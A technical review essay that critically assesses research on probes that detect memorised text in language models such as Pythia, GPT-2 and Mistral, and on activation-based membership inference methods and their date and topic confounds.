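The 99.9 per cent figure measures agreement with neuron 1857. The labelling procedure doesn't check whether Pythia can continue these passages from their openings, so if the neuron mislabels an ordinary disclaimer as memorised text, a probe that makes the same error is scored as correct. By the formula above, a linear probe on the activation after layer 9 can nearly reproduce the neuron's labels by copying the neuron's weights, whatever the neuron responds to, so agreement at that layer is almost automatic. The ten-token rule makes the task easier still by excluding passages where the neuron's value keeps crossing the threshold.

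The labels also depended partly on predictability. Slonski excluded any run that the neuron marked as memorised if its average loss was above 2. Loss is the negative log-probability, so a loss of 2 corresponds to about a 14 per cent chance per token. This exclusion made the memorised class at least moderately predictable. He describes no such limit for the unmemorised runs.

Another problem, which the paper itself raises, is that the memorised tokens came mainly from books, speeches, licences and disclaimers, while the unmemorised ones could come from anywhere. A probe could therefore score well by recognising the type of text. The results on speeches suggest that this is a problem in the early layers. At layer 3, memorised speeches averaged 80 on the probe's scale from 0 to 100 and unmemorised speeches averaged 32, a much weaker separation than the accuracy on the large test set would suggest.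 By layer 9 the averages were 99.8 and 0.2.

To deal with this, Slonski also tested a probe on a curated set in which the memorised and unmemorised samples came from the same sources, and accuracy was again close to 100 per cent. The value of this test depends on whether the samples were new. Slonski never says that they were, and his introduction seems to use "curated" for the texts of the first stage. If they are the same texts, high accuracy was almost guaranteed, because he had picked the neuron for separating them and then trained the probes to match the neuron. He also reports this test only for the two-layer probe, which can draw a curved boundary, so the result is weak evidence about a linear one.

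I would therefore put more weight on the first stage's 99 per cent than on the second stage's 99.9.

### Certainty and stock wording

Slonski found that unit 1668 separated recited text from other text better than any other unit in the residual stream, at every layer. This unit tracks the model's certainty about the next token, with lower values going with greater certainty from layer 4 onwards. At layer 13, its correlation with the probability of the model's top prediction was about −0.7, so it accounted for roughly half the variation in that probability. Its value was low for recited text, but also for repeated text, recalled facts and half-finished words.

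If he had used the top-ranked unit in the residual stream, he would have labelled two million tokens by confidence. He included predictable but unmemorised examples to rule out such units. However, he does not report how many he used or neuron 1857's accuracy on them, so it is hard to tell how well the control worked.

Slonski also read 1,000 of the probe's errors, which were runs it classified as memorised despite an average loss above 2.

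| Type of text | Share | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| A few large losses | 79.2% | Standard templates with a changed name or detail |
| Calls to action | 10.6% | "Click here to..." |
| Disclaimers | 7.4% | "By clicking next, you agree that we..." |
| Other | 2.8% | Unexplained |

He counts the first group as genuinely memorised because the model knows the template and misses only the parts that vary. That is debatable. *Position* (2026) notes that apparent memorisation after a single exposure is often reconstruction from a template or a frequent pattern. Most such texts would also score low on counterfactual memorisation, as the near-identical notices about stock options did.

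Slonski counts the calls to action and disclaimers as false alarms. The neurons from the first stage also flagged them, so the error came from the labels used to train the probes. The model predicted these short texts rather badly on average, which is some evidence that the detector was not just measuring confidence.

All of this would make sense if neuron 1857 responds to stock wording, meaning phrases that recur across many documents. The original 100 pairs cannot distinguish this from memorisation, because the famous speeches and licences also recur across many documents, and their obscure partners presumably do so much less. A better control would be text that the model has seen often but cannot recite. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) includes such a control group for the Pythia models. It counts a sequence as memorised if the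 model, given 32 tokens, produces the next 32 exactly, and the control group consists of sequences that occur more than five times in the training data but fail this test. If neuron 1857 fired on that group as well, it would be detecting familiarity or frequency.

Slonski's own remedy was to train new probes on a graded label. Unmemorised tokens kept a label of 0, and each token that the neuron had marked as memorised received

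$$\text{label} = \left(1 - \frac{\min(\text{loss}, 2)}{2}\right)^2$$

so that a loss of 0 gives 1, a loss of 1 gives 0.25, and a loss of 2 or more gives 0. The average score on misclassified tokens fell from 0.91 to 0.27, while the average on correctly classified memorised tokens fell only from 0.94 to 0.82. The new probe is probably more useful for flagging text that the model is actually reciting. As evidence for a memorisation direction it is weaker, though, because predictability is now explicitly part of what the probe learns.

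### Changing the text around a passage

Slonski then tried to fool the probe by altering the prompt. He used speeches for all these tests and focused on the first 20 usable tokens of each. Pythia 1B's last layer is layer 15.

| Text | Score at layer 9 | Score at layer 15 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised speech, unaltered | 99.8 | 98.6 | 0.15 |
| Attributed to the wrong source | 99.8 | 98.9 | 0.14 |
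| In the middle of a random book | 90.2 | 89.9 | 0.66 |
| After five versions rewritten with synonyms | 50.4 | 47.2 | 0.92 |
| The same, with the speech itself also rewritten | 0.2 | 4.2 | 1.26 |
| After five exact copies | 37.6 | 40.8 | not given |
| Unmemorised speech, unaltered | 0.2 | 0.0 | not given |
| After five other unmemorised speeches | 0.4 | 0.0 | not given |
| After five memorised speeches | 52.0 | 25.1 | not given |

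The last row is the most problematic for a detector. Placing five memorised speeches before an unrelated, unmemorised speech raised its score to 52 at layer 9 and 25 at layer 15, but hardly changed the model's predictions. The effect usually faded after the first 20 tokens. A high score can therefore reflect earlier text in the prompt, and a detector that relied on it could wrongly flag new text as memorised when it follows a famous quotation.

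Memorised speeches were harder to disguise. Calling one "a random text" or naming the wrong source made almost no difference. Unexpectedly, putting five reworded versions of the speech in front of it halved the memorisation score and raised the loss from 0.15 to 0.92, equivalent to the chance of each correct token falling from about 86 to 40 per cent. The score from Slonski's repetition probe rose from 0 to 52 at layer 9. With five exact copies, the repetition score was 100 from layer 3 onwards. Slonski describes this as a tug-of-war in which the model tends to copy from the prompt rather than recall from memory, although he is not certain that the two mechanisms compete.

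Some of this trade-off may come from his labels. He chose the labelling neuron partly for its low scores on repeated text, so a probe trained to imitate it should also give a lower score to a speech that appears several times in the prompt. The labels cannot explain the rise in loss, because loss is computed from the model's output and doesn't depend on the probe. That rise shows that reworded copies do interfere with recitation.

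The exact copies should make the speech at least as easy to predict as before, but the memorisation score fell by more than half. This would not happen if the probe measured only the model's confidence.

When Slonski rewrote the target speech as well, the score at layer 9 fell to 0.2, the same as for an unmemorised speech. The loss was 1.26, compared with 1.7 for unmemorised speeches altered the same way, and he concludes that some memory of the original remains. If so, the probe does not detect it, which fits his description of the method as mainly a detector of verbatim memorisation. The loss may also be lower because famous speeches are a little easier to predict.

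In another test he put a full stop after every word, as in "I . have . the . best . mom". The model became much worse at predicting the next word, but the probe could still identify the memorised speeches, though with lower scores. With a full stop after every tenth word, the model had trouble only with the word straight after each full stop. In one speech it normally gave "blood" a probability of 100 per cent after "tears and". With a full stop before "blood", it gave 50 per cent to "blood" and 50 per cent to "sweat".

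The probe's score diverged from the model's predictions in both this test and the one with five memorised speeches. The score seems to depend more on whether the model treats the passage as familiar than on whether it can predict the next word. Slonski also suppressed recitation by subtracting along the probes' directions while the model ran, which tests more directly whether the model uses those directions.

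### How far to trust one neuron

Researchers have often been wary of single neurons because many respond to several unrelated things, but work from late 2026 makes this less of a worry. In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90 per cent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative values as separate poles. He adds that the figure depends on how one treats weak activations. For GPT-2 XL, an older model much closer in size to Pythia 1B, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives his estimate as about 70 per cent of 500 randomly chosen neurons.

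*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of sampled cases. This finding is about what a neuron adds to the residual stream, but a detector relies on what makes the neuron fire, which can differ. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, so using it to detect scripture would also flag texts about hacking.

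In Pythia 1B, neuron 5422 in layer 11 separates memorised from unmemorised tokens, but its values for the word "the" form a separate cluster, so one threshold won't suit every token. Slonski's main example, neuron 6181 in layer 10, has values as low as −6 on memorised text. Pythia's activation function, GELU, never returns anything below about −0.17, so he must have recorded these values before applying it. After GELU, the neuron's output on memorised text is close to zero, so if it plays any part in recitation, it does so by switching off.

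A probe trained on good labels should usually do better than a single neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that single neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword search does, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Slonski's probes had little chance to gain this advantage because their labels came from a neuron.

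It is also unclear whether a larger model would have an equivalent of neuron 1857. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep active on each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, so any one neuron may well matter less in larger models.

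Rupa and Andy's work comes closest to replicating Slonski's on larger models. Their models included Pythia 1B and Mistral-7B. They did not reuse Slonski's neuron or his labels, so their tests on held-out passages avoid the circularity in his second stage.

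## Probes tested on passages they have never seen

The held-out-passage tests by Rupa and Andy are the most direct evidence so far on whether memorised passages have a direction in common.

### The test and its results

With seven pairs and 24 neutral openings, each test trains the probe on 288 activations per layer from six pairs and scores it on the 48 from the pair left out. If each memorised passage had only a distinguishing feature of its own, the probe would classify both texts in the left-out pair as new and score 0.5. A score reliably above 0.5 requires some feature that memorised passages share.

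To allow for marks that have nothing to do with memorisation, Rupa and Andy subtract the accuracy of their paraphrase control. Writing $A_\ell(X, Y)$ for the held-out accuracy of a probe that separates texts $X$ from texts $Y$ at layer $\ell$, the memorisation-specific gap is

$$g_\ell = A_\ell(\text{memorised}, \text{paraphrases}_1) - A_\ell(\text{paraphrases}_1, \text{paraphrases}_2)$$

They average this over all layers, leaving out the starting vectors because token identity is too easy to read there.

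| Model | Memorised passages | Accuracy, memorised against paraphrases | Accuracy, paraphrases against paraphrases | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 7 | 0.772 | 0.449 | +0.323 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 7 | 0.749 | 0.558 | +0.191 |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | 0.907 | 0.608 | +0.299 |

With a slightly different pool of eight passages, the average for Pythia-70M is +0.347. The revised paper gives +0.297 for Mistral-7B.

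Rupa and Andy also ran a fixed set of seven passages through four sizes of Pythia. The average gap was +0.323 at 70 million parameters, +0.278 at 160 million, +0.334 at 410 million and +0.274 at 1 billion. The gap shows no trend with model size, so the effect does not seem limited to very small models. The gap peaks at different depths in different models, at layer 4 of 6 in Pythia-70M, layer 21 of 24 in GPT-2 Medium and layer 11 of 32 in Mistral-7B.

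These averages are less precise than they look. For GPT-2 Medium, resampling the 24 openings 100 times gave a 95 per cent interval of 0.184 to 0.203. Changing the probe's random seed made no difference, as expected, because logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution. Neither check shows how the gap would vary with other passages, and there are only seven. Random guessing would identify the memorised text in all seven pairs once in 128 attempts on average, and choosing the best of 24 layers makes a perfect score by chance more likely.

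Dropping one passage at a time is more informative. In GPT-2 Medium, the average gap then ranged from 0.095 to 0.250. It stayed positive every time, but dropping the BSD licence alone cut it in half.

### When the baseline falls below chance

In the table, Pythia-70M has a much larger gap than GPT-2 Medium, although the two models have almost the same accuracy on memorised passages. Most of the difference comes from the paraphrase baseline, which averages 0.449 in Pythia-70M. This is below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so subtracting it makes the gap larger.

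Leaving out one pair at a time can produce such scores when the pairs have nothing in common. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the two activations in pair $i$, and suppose that these differences happen to add up to zero. When the researcher leaves out pair $j$ and fits a difference-of-means direction on the rest, the direction is proportional to

$$\sum_{i \neq j} d_i = -d_j$$

which points exactly the wrong way for the left-out pair. With three pairs whose differences are (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), for example, leaving out the first gives a direction proportional to (−2, 0), and the probe ranks the first pair backwards. The same happens with the other two. A probe trained this way gets every ranking wrong, although no direction is common to the three pairs. Real differences won't cancel exactly, but careful matching makes it more likely that they nearly do.

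Accuracy cannot exceed 1, so a gap above 0.5 requires a baseline below chance. Pythia-70M's peak of +0.643 at layer 4 means that the baseline there was at most 0.357. If baselines below 0.5 were counted as 0.5, the peak would be at most 0.5 and the average at most 0.27. The effect would still be substantial, but the comparison between models would look different.

The problem is more serious in a robustness check in the May 2026 version, where Rupa and Andy used seven licences each for Pythia-70M and Mistral-7B and reported average gaps of +0.583 and +0.699. For Mistral-7B, the gap rose by 0.400, but accuracy on memorised passages could rise by at most 0.093 from its earlier average of 0.907. The baseline must therefore have fallen by at least 0.307, to about 0.30 or lower. Mistral-7B's larger gap mostly reflects paraphrases that the second probe sorted backwards, so it is not good evidence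 that licences share a stronger signal than the mixed pool does. It would be safer to report the two accuracies side by side.

### What the controls remove

The subtraction does not remove everything unrelated to memorisation, since an untrained Pythia-70M still has an average gap of +0.188. Its gap is +0.327 at the first layer and −0.042 at the last. In one run in the May version, the trained model's gap at the first layer was +0.324, almost the same as the untrained model's.

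The trained model's gap is largest at layer 4. At layer 6 it was still +0.381 in that run, while the untrained model had no gap there. Training has produced a difference between these two groups of texts, and the probe detects it on passages it has not seen.

The test with matched vocabulary supports this reading. On the starting vectors of Pythia-70M, accuracy fell from 0.79 with ordinary controls to 0.36 with matched ones, so the signal there had come from vocabulary alone. From layer 2 onwards, accuracy with matched controls stayed between 0.64 and 0.73. At most one of the 12 passages scored below chance at each of these layers, so the remaining signal is weak but fairly consistent across passages.

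The 19 unmemorised legal passages show how the behaviour of probes trained on GPT-2 Medium's seven original pairs changes with depth.

| Layer of GPT-2 Medium | Held-out accuracy on the original pairs | Unmemorised legal text classified as memorised |
|---|---|---|
| Starting vectors | 0.774 | 93.9% |
| 1 | 0.988 | 82.5% |
| 11 | 0.929 | 15.8% |
| 15 | 0.929 | 14.0% |
| 21 | 0.929 | 14.9% |
| 24 | 0.929 | 7.0% |

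The first-layer probe has the highest held-out accuracy in the table, but it classifies most of the unmemorised legal text as memorised. It relies mostly on legal style or vocabulary, which also separates new licences from their paraphrases. Passing the held-out-passage test is therefore not enough to show that a probe detects memorisation.

By layer 11 the error drops to about three passages in 19, and by the last layer to between one and two in 19. Legal style can't explain the result at those layers. However, Rupa and Andy ran this control on only one model with one random seed, so its result is less certain than those they repeated across models.

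To get a larger pool of passages, Rupa and Andy searched the Pile, the public collection of text on which Pythia was trained, and found 30. They therefore know that each passage was in the training data and do not have to infer this from the model's confidence. The gap peaks at +0.413, and removing any one passage leaves the peak between 0.362 and 0.459. Accuracy at the peak is 10.5 standard deviations above the average for shuffled labels.

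With 30 passages, luck is no longer a serious explanation for the result. But 28 of them come from GitHub, the code-hosting site, so they mainly test whether a direction carries over from one piece of software-related text to another, and have little bearing on speeches, scripture or news.

### Does the probe detect confidence?

None of these controls rules out that the direction tracks predictability rather than memorisation. The paraphrases, the Pile controls and the unmemorised legal passages are all far less predictable than the memorised passages. The unmemorised legal passages all had average log-probabilities below −2.0, while the memorised texts in that experiment ranged from −0.54 to −0.002. A probe that detected only the model's confidence would get roughly the same results in all these tests.

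The comparison with an untrained model doesn't rule out confidence as the explanation either. An untrained model's predictions are close to random on every text, so confidence differs between texts only after training. We would expect a direction for confidence to be clearest in the deeper layers, where the model is close to choosing the next token. The memorisation gap also appears only after training and is clearest in the deeper layers. In Pythia 1B, one of the models in the size series, Slonski's unit 1668 already provides a direction for confidence.

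In the May version, Rupa and Andy trained a toy model, a four-layer transformer with about 800,000 parameters, on sentences giving launch codes for invented projects. Nine projects always had the same five-digit code. Nine others got a new random code in every epoch, so there was nothing to memorise. All the texts followed the same template, which removes nearly all differences in topic and style. In held-out tests, the probe's accuracy rose from 0.66 at the starting vectors to 1.00 at the last layer.

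The score of 1.00 does not establish a shared memorisation direction, because a probe that detected only the model's confidence could also have achieved it. The probe read the activation just before the code began, when the model gave each memorised code a probability of at least 0.978. For the other projects, the model's uncertainty about the first digit was 3.34 bits, practically the same as for a random choice among ten digits (3.32 bits). The groups therefore differed as much in confidence as in memorisation.

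The repetition control would be easy to apply to this toy model. A researcher could state one of the random codes earlier in the prompt and check whether the existing probe classifies it as memorised. A model this small might first need to be trained to copy from the prompt.

### Licences, code and pseudo-Latin

Accuracy also varies widely between passages, which the averages don't show. The table gives each passage's held-out accuracy at two layers of GPT-2 Medium and, for passages in the Mistral-7B pool, the average over layers 3 to 10 of that model.

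| Passage | GPT-2 Medium, layer 12 | GPT-2 Medium, layer 21 | Mistral-7B, layers 3–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT licence | 0.958 | 0.667 | 0.938 |
| Apache licence | 0.958 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| GPL header | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| BSD licence | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.740 |
| Creative Commons notice | 1.000 | 1.000 | – |
| Stock line of Python | 0.500 | 1.000 | – |
| "Lorem ipsum" | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.557 |

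At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the probe recognises only licences. Rupa and Andy class the Creative Commons notice as web prose, but it is also a licence, so a probe trained without it still has four other licences to train on. The pool contains nothing similar to the line of Python or the pseudo-Latin "Lorem ipsum", and both score exactly 0.5, as expected if each had its own mark or none at all. Mistral-7B's middle layers show much the same contrast, with "Lorem ipsum" close to chance. GPT-2 Medium's average gap rises from 0.191 to 0.250 without "Lorem ipsum" and to 0.228 without the Python.

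By layer 21 both passages score 1.000, so licences, Python and pseudo-Latin must share some feature at that layer that their controls lack. In the May version, Rupa and Andy suggest instead that the probe detects features of individual passages that emerge late in the model. That can't explain the scores, because a feature found in only one passage can't help the probe classify that passage when it is left out of training.

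The results at layer 21 are consistent with a general memorisation direction, but also with confidence, which should be similar for any text the model can recite. This layer therefore gives the best evidence for a direction that spans different kinds of text, but confidence is also hardest to rule out there. The test includes one passage each of Python and pseudo-Latin, and the MIT licence, the most familiar example, drops to 0.667 at this layer.

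### Secrets planted by fine-tuning

If the direction marks memorisation in general, it should also pick out text that a model has memorised recently. Rupa and Andy tested this by fine-tuning Pythia-70M on the sentence "The launch code for Project Orion is 88492". They stopped once the sentence's average log-probability rose above −0.3, or about a 74 per cent chance per token, and checked that the model still had the natural passages, which were licences, memorised. They then trained a probe on the licences and applied it to the planted sentence and a matched decoy.

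Accuracy was close to 0.5 at all six layers. The researchers then planted five secrets at once and ran the held-out-passage test on them to see whether planted secrets at least resemble one another. The probe's average accuracy was 0.44, compared with a baseline of 0.70 for unmemorised texts, so the gap as defined for the natural passages was −0.26.

Rupa and Andy conclude that natural memorisation and rapid fine-tuning leave different traces. The experiment is evidence against a single direction that marks everything a model can recite. It is less clear why the probe failed on launch codes, because they differ from licences in much more than how the model learned them. At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, a probe trained mostly on licences also failed on Python and pseudo-Latin, which the model had memorised naturally. Planting an invented licence through fine-tuning would be a cleaner test. If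 a probe trained on real licences classified it as memorised, the failure on launch codes would probably be due to the type of text.

The result is at best weak evidence against the view that the probe detects only confidence. The model had become confident about the secret, so a pure confidence detector should arguably have flagged it. But activations at a passage's last token reflect what the model predicts will come next. An extract from a licence usually has a well-known continuation, while a launch code at the end of a sentence may have none. The score of 0.5 also does not show whether the probe classified the secret and the decoy both as new or both as memorised.

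Unlike the five planted secrets, the toy model's nine memorised codes shared a direction. This could be because the toy model learned its codes over a full training run, or because the probe read it just before each code, where the model's confidence was most relevant.

### Changes between versions, and independent evidence

The May version and the later revision report the same main averages for the three models. Rupa and Andy claim in both that the direction carries over to unseen passages and that the model hardly needs it for recitation. The revision adds the Pythia size series and the pool from the Pile, which considerably strengthens the evidence that the effect is repeatable.

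In May, Rupa and Andy wrote that the signal generalises within formal English but not to very different kinds of text, and that code and placeholder text stay near chance throughout. Their own figures for layer 21 contradict the claim about code and placeholder text. In the revision, they instead emphasise that held-out passages from all four types score above the paraphrase baseline in GPT-2 Medium, and conclude that the result does not depend on any single type of text. That is a fair description of layer 21, but the failures at layer 12 still matter to anyone who wants one detector for all kinds of text.

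They also corrected the comparison with an untrained model. In the May version, they put the trained model's gap at about 16 times the untrained model's, although the figures beside it are +0.347 and +0.19, a ratio of less than two. In the revision, they compare +0.323 with +0.188 on the same seven passages and acknowledge that architecture accounts for part of the effect. The planted-secret experiment remains in an appendix but is not among the revision's main findings.

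Two discrepancies are harder to resolve. First, an appendix to the May version describes each control as the opening of a memorised passage followed by a random completion of the same length, while the revision describes paraphrases that replace distinctive terms and keep the style. These would be very different controls, yet the average gaps are identical. Second, the gap at layer 4 of Pythia-70M before projecting out the direction is +0.443 in the May version and +0.643 in the revision, although both describe using seven memorised passages. Rupa and Andy have released their texts and results, so another group could check both points.

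No other group appears to have repeated the held-out-passage test. The closest independent work is by Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, who label memorisation in a way that would help with the confidence problem. They compare the target model with a reference model that knows the same subject but has had less exposure to the passage. For the token $x_t$ they compute

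$$\omega_t = \log p_{\text{target}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text before it. In "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", both models expect "is", so its score is near zero however confident the target may be. The digits score highly only if the target has learned them and the reference has not.

Scores from a pair of Pythia-2.8B models had an AUROC of 0.95 for identifying the tokens whose probability in Pythia-6.9B rose most when the passage was in the training data. Pythia-6.9B's confidence alone had an AUROC of 0.48, no better than guessing. Choosing passages by log-probability, as Rupa and Andy did for their main pools, could therefore select many texts that the model predicts well for reasons unrelated to having trained on them.

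A better held-out-passage test could use memorised passages and controls that match on the target model's confidence but differ on $\omega_t$. It would need different passages, because the reference model has probably seen the MIT licence many times too. The licence would then score close to zero on $\omega_t$, as it would on counterfactual memorisation. The test would also need to read more than the last token, which may well not be among the highest-scoring positions in a passage. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, Zhang and colleagues found that the top tenth of positions held between 30 and 89 per cent of the total positive score.

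## Probes for membership and for training order

Slonski and Rupa and Andy trained their probes on text that a model can recite, which is only a small part of its training data. Other researchers ask whether activations show that a model was trained on a text at all. A direction that marked training texts could easily be mistaken for a memorisation direction, because a model has normally been trained on the passages it recites and not on the control texts.

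### Membership inference and the AUC

Membership inference means deciding whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Privacy researchers call a method for doing this an attack. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) gives the usual form, in which a function $f$ assigns a score to a text $x$ and the attack predicts "member" if

$$f(x) \geq \epsilon$$

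for some threshold $\epsilon$. Most attacks compute the score from the model's token probabilities, on the assumption that training on a text makes the model better at predicting it. The simplest attack uses the loss. Another, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens. Reference attacks compare the loss with that of a second model, to allow for text that is easy to predict anyway.

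The usual measure of success is the AUROC, which papers on membership inference often shorten to AUC. Here it is the share of pairs, each with one member and one non-member, in which the member scores higher, with ties counting as half. Suppose three members score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three non-members score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The members score higher than three, two and two of the non-members, respectively, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78.

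An average over all pairs is a poor guide to how far to trust a single claim that a text was in the training data, which matters in a dispute over copyright or privacy. Many papers therefore also report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, such as 1 per cent. This is the share of members that an attack identifies when its threshold is strict enough to flag only 1 per cent of non-members. Random guessing would identify 1 per cent of members.

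### Two attacks that use activations

A membership probe needs labelled examples, but developers rarely disclose their training data. In *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) made their own labelled examples. They collected texts published after the model's release, or had ChatGPT write similar ones, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on a random half, which they labelled as members. They fitted a logistic-regression probe to separate the two halves using the copy's last-token activations, then applied it to the original model to look for texts from its pre-training.

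The random labels are a strength because the two halves differ systematically only in whether the copy trained on them. As *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out, fine-tuning any model on any corpus gives perfect membership labels. For their main tests, however, Liu and colleagues used two benchmarks that split members from non-members by date, WikiMIA and their own ArxivMIA. WikiMIA, from *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023), takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages dated 2023 or later. ArxivMIA compares older abstracts of scientific papers with abstracts from 2024.

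On WikiMIA, the probe's AUC was 0.698 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.681 for OPT-6.7B, slightly above the best attack based on the models' outputs (0.655 and 0.658). On ArxivMIA, it was 0.592 for TinyLLaMA-1.1B and 0.603 for OpenLLaMA-13B. Liu and colleagues used a fifth of the benchmark to choose the best layer for each model and dataset, but do not report which ones.

The prompt may have introduced another confound. It presented each text as a statement followed by a question about whether it was correct, which raised the AUC on ArxivMIA from 0.543 to 0.592. An activation just before the answer should carry information about that answer. The training data of a model released before 2023 may well cover the older events in WikiMIA but cannot cover the newer ones, so a direction for "probably true" could separate the two groups even if the model had never trained on those particular pages.

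In *LUMIA*, Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2024) trained probes directly on the benchmarks. At each layer of models from the Pythia and GPT-Neo families, they averaged a text's activations over all its tokens, trained a probe on 80 per cent of the texts and tested it on the rest. They report the AUC of the best layer, which was 0.99 on WikiMIA. They call the probes linear but implemented them as multilayer perceptrons, which can usually learn curved boundaries. Even a sound result would therefore be weaker evidence for a single direction than one from a linear probe.

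On benchmarks split by date, the AUC of probes on Pythia peaked at about layers 3 to 5. On Mimir, a benchmark drawn from different parts of the Pile, it peaked around layer 10 and again between layers 15 and 18. Probes on GPT-Neo did best around layer 25. The early-layer probes of Slonski and of Rupa and Andy tended to wrongly classify text in a biblical or legal style as memorised, so Pythia's early peak on the date-split benchmarks suggests that the probes there were detecting vocabulary or topic.

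### Guessing membership without the model

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested this kind of explanation by trying to identify the members in eight published benchmarks from the text alone, without querying any model. They did better than the best published attack on all eight, though sometimes only slightly.

Their methods were simple. On WikiMIA, checking whether the latest date in a text fell before 2023 identified 52.3 per cent of members at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. A classifier trained on word counts identified 94.7 per cent, compared with 43.2 per cent for the best published attack. On a benchmark of old books from Project Gutenberg, the members were books added to the site before February 2019, and the non-members were added later. Small clues, such as a link in the site's prefaces that had changed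 from ".htm" to ".html", helped to identify 55.1 per cent of members at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, compared with 18.8 per cent for the best published attack.

The table compares the AUCs of these blind classifiers with those of the two probe methods. The blind results for WikiMIA and Gutenberg are the ones Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues quote.

| Benchmark split by date | Blind classifier | LUMIA | Liu and colleagues, best result |
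|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Gutenberg | 0.96 | 0.98 | – |
| Temporal Wikipedia | 0.80 | 0.93 | – |
| Temporal arXiv | 0.75 | 0.86 | – |
| ArxivMIA, computer science | – | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| ArxivMIA, mathematics | – | 0.65 | 0.57 |

LUMIA clearly outperforms the blind classifiers on two of these benchmarks, but this is not good evidence that it detects membership. Activations contain much more detail about a text than word counts do, so a classifier trained on them should also be better at predicting a text's date or topic. A fairer comparison would be to train the same probe on activations from a model that had trained on neither group. If that probe did equally well, LUMIA's result would not be evidence that it detects membership.

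Liu and colleagues' probe has a much lower AUC on WikiMIA, partly because it could not learn the date difference from its training labels. I would therefore trust its modest score more than LUMIA's 0.99, although the model's general knowledge of older events could still explain the lower score.

Narrowing the gap in dates reduces the problem but does not solve it. Matthieu Meeus and colleagues compared scientific papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023, and their best attack identified only 2.5 per cent of members at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Das and colleagues identified 2.7 per cent by looking for particular words. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy", a label linked to a conference deadline that month. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues,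 2025) instead compares old and new versions of the same Wikipedia articles, which removes most differences in topic but not the difference in date.

### Random splits

The best test draws members and non-members from a random split of one collection. The Pile has an official test set for this purpose, and Michael Duan and colleagues used the Pile to build Mimir. Mimir also filters non-members by the percentage of their short word sequences that appear in the training data. The light filter allows up to 80 per cent of a text's 13-word sequences to appear there, which keeps the non-members fairly close to a random split. The strict filter allows only 20 per cent of 7-word sequences, which leaves mostly unusual texts.

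Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues report these AUCs for Pythia-12B. The middle column gives the best of four attacks that use only the model's outputs.

| Part of the Pile | LUMIA, light filter | Best output-based attack, light filter | LUMIA, strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.570 | 0.578 | 0.690 |
| PubMed | 0.580 | 0.559 | 0.980 |
| General web pages | 0.600 | 0.582 | 0.660 |
| arXiv | 0.577 | 0.555 | 0.800 |
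| Mathematics problems | 0.600 | 0.514 | 0.950 |
| Hacker News | 0.584 | 0.549 | 0.690 |
| GitHub | 0.770 | 0.690 | 0.930 |

With the light filter, LUMIA's AUC averages 0.585 outside GitHub. On PubMed, switching only the filter, from light to strict, raises the AUC from 0.58 to 0.98. Some of that increase may be legitimate. In *What Really is a Member?*, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) note that training and non-training texts often overlap so much that an exact-match definition of membership becomes ambiguous. The strict filter removes such borderline cases. But it also makes the non-members less typical, and a trained probe can learn that difference just as it can learn a difference in date.

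Even 0.585 is probably a little too high, because Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues do not describe a separate test set for choosing the best layer. Each test contained about 400 texts, so chance typically moves the AUC of a useless probe by about 0.03 in a single run. They averaged three runs on Pythia-12B, which has 36 layers. If the layers were independent, the best of 36 useless probes would reach about 0.54 by chance, or 0.56 if they picked the best layer separately in each run. Neighbouring layers give similar scores, so the true inflation should be smaller, but it could still account for a good part of the advantage over guessing.

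GitHub is the exception, at 0.770. Attacks based on the model's outputs also do much better there, so the probe may be detecting memorisation of code. It may also be detecting an effect of the filter, since code is repetitive and even the light filter could remove many typical files from the non-members.

Liu and colleagues ran one test that comes close to a random split. They used Contam-1.4b, whose developers had deliberately added questions from standard benchmarks to its training data, and took the non-members from the same benchmarks. The probe's AUC was 0.540 for questions that appeared once in the training data and 0.519 for questions that appeared twice. With about 800 texts of each kind in the test, the first result is probably a real but tiny effect, and the second is hard to distinguish from guessing.

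Attacks that use only outputs also struggle under these conditions. *G-Drift MIA* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 review of the field, *Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere* by Meeus and colleagues, for the finding that many attacks perform nearly at random once biases between the two groups are removed. It also cites Jamie Hayes and colleagues (2025) on stronger attacks, which calibrate the result for each text using reference models trained with and without it. Even these had limited success on GPT-2-style models trained on realistic amounts of data.

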